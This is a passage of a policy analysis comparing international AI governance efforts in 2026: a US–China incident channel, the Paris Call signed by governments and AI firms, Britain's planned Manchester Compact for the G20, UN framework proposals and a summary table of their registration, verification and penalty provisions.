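A channel for AI incident alerts is usually compared to the Cold War hotline, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other at once of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation, which gave officials a clearer idea of when to send a message. In 1987 they agreed to open centres for such notices, and these later carried many of the declarations that arms control treaties required. An AI channel could develop in the same way, from incident alerts to notices of large training runs. But the two countries took more than two decades to get that far, and they were also negotiating limits on their weapons.

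Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI for global competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. The channel fits that description well, because neither government has to slow a project or admit an inspector to use it.

### The Paris Call

France had not signed the Nordic call by 22 September, but it hosted its own meeting on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six signatory governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All but France had been among the first to back the Nordic call.

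The ten companies that signed are a more important addition. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI. Two of the leading American laboratories have therefore accepted international commitments that their own government has not. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

The signatories promised a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository that could hold test methods, risk assessments and stress-test results. The repository is the closest thing to a register in any of the official texts, but it would list test results rather than projects, so a laboratory could run an undeclared project without leaving an obvious gap.

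The declaration also commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. An authority with weak standards, or none, would have little to enforce.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the companies also promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism is fair, since the declaration sets no deadlines, no common limits on risk and no penalties for companies that break their promises. The promises could still matter if a court or regulator compared a developer's conduct with what it had signed.

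### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration of February 2025, but for almost the opposite reason to the United States. Its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. By 22 September 2026 Britain had not signed the Nordic call either, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker his own global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

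On 30 November Burnham named the proposal the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham says it is urgent because AI may soon improve itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that people must always keep control.

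The G20 has a great advantage over the other forums because both the United States and China belong to it, as do Russia, India and the European Union. But its declarations aren't legally binding, and because it works by consensus, any member could have a strong clause on inspections removed. Britain might get an agreement there that is broader than the Nordic call but more weakly worded.

Britain and Norway also said they would explore sharing methods for testing advanced AI and making international rules more compatible, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November. The statement expressly creates no legal obligations. Sharing methods could help inspectors in different countries agree on what a test result means, which any later system of verification would need.

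### The United Nations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has favoured some form of international AI agency for longer than most national leaders have. In June 2023 he welcomed the idea of one inspired by the IAEA, but noted that only member states could create it. A UN advisory body did not recommend an agency in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, but said that one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce might become necessary if the risks grew more serious.

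In June 2026, the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", either by itself or through malicious users, according to UN India's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The next month, Guterres opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva and called for a global system of governance, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). The Stack reports that a second conference will follow in May 2027.

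On 23 November Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Earlier agencies took much longer to set up. The IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, even though both superpowers joined. A framework with inspections would probably take at least as long, though one limited to general principles could be ready sooner.

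Guterres can propose a framework but can't impose one. The Stack notes that the UN has very limited power to enforce rules directly. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, made a related point in Geneva. Asked how poorer countries could get real power over AI's rules, she replied that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

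At the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, questioned whether the Council was the right place for the subject and said the necessary expert discussion could take several years. Russia's agreement matters less than China's or America's for limiting frontier training, because Russia has far fewer advanced chips. But it could veto any sanctions that an enforcement body asked the Council to impose.

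### What each initiative offers

| Initiative | Registration | Verification | Penalties | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic call, September 2026 | None | States would explore an institution to enable it | None | Neither had signed by 25 September |
| Carney's "technology stability" body | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Neither has publicly backed it |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Repository of test results, not projects | Independent evaluation under national oversight | None | Neither signed; OpenAI and Anthropic did |
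| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Disclosure of risks and incidents | Independent checks, without details so far | None announced | Both are in the G20, but neither has agreed |
| UK–Norway statement, November 2026 | None | Possible sharing of test methods | None | Not involved |
| Guterres's framework, requested by late 2027 | Not specified | Independent oversight | Not specified | US rejects central control; China favours a UN role |
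| World AI Cooperation Organization | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed | China's own proposal |
| US–China channel and dialogue | Alerts about incidents, with no published list of triggers | None announced | None | Both agreed to it |
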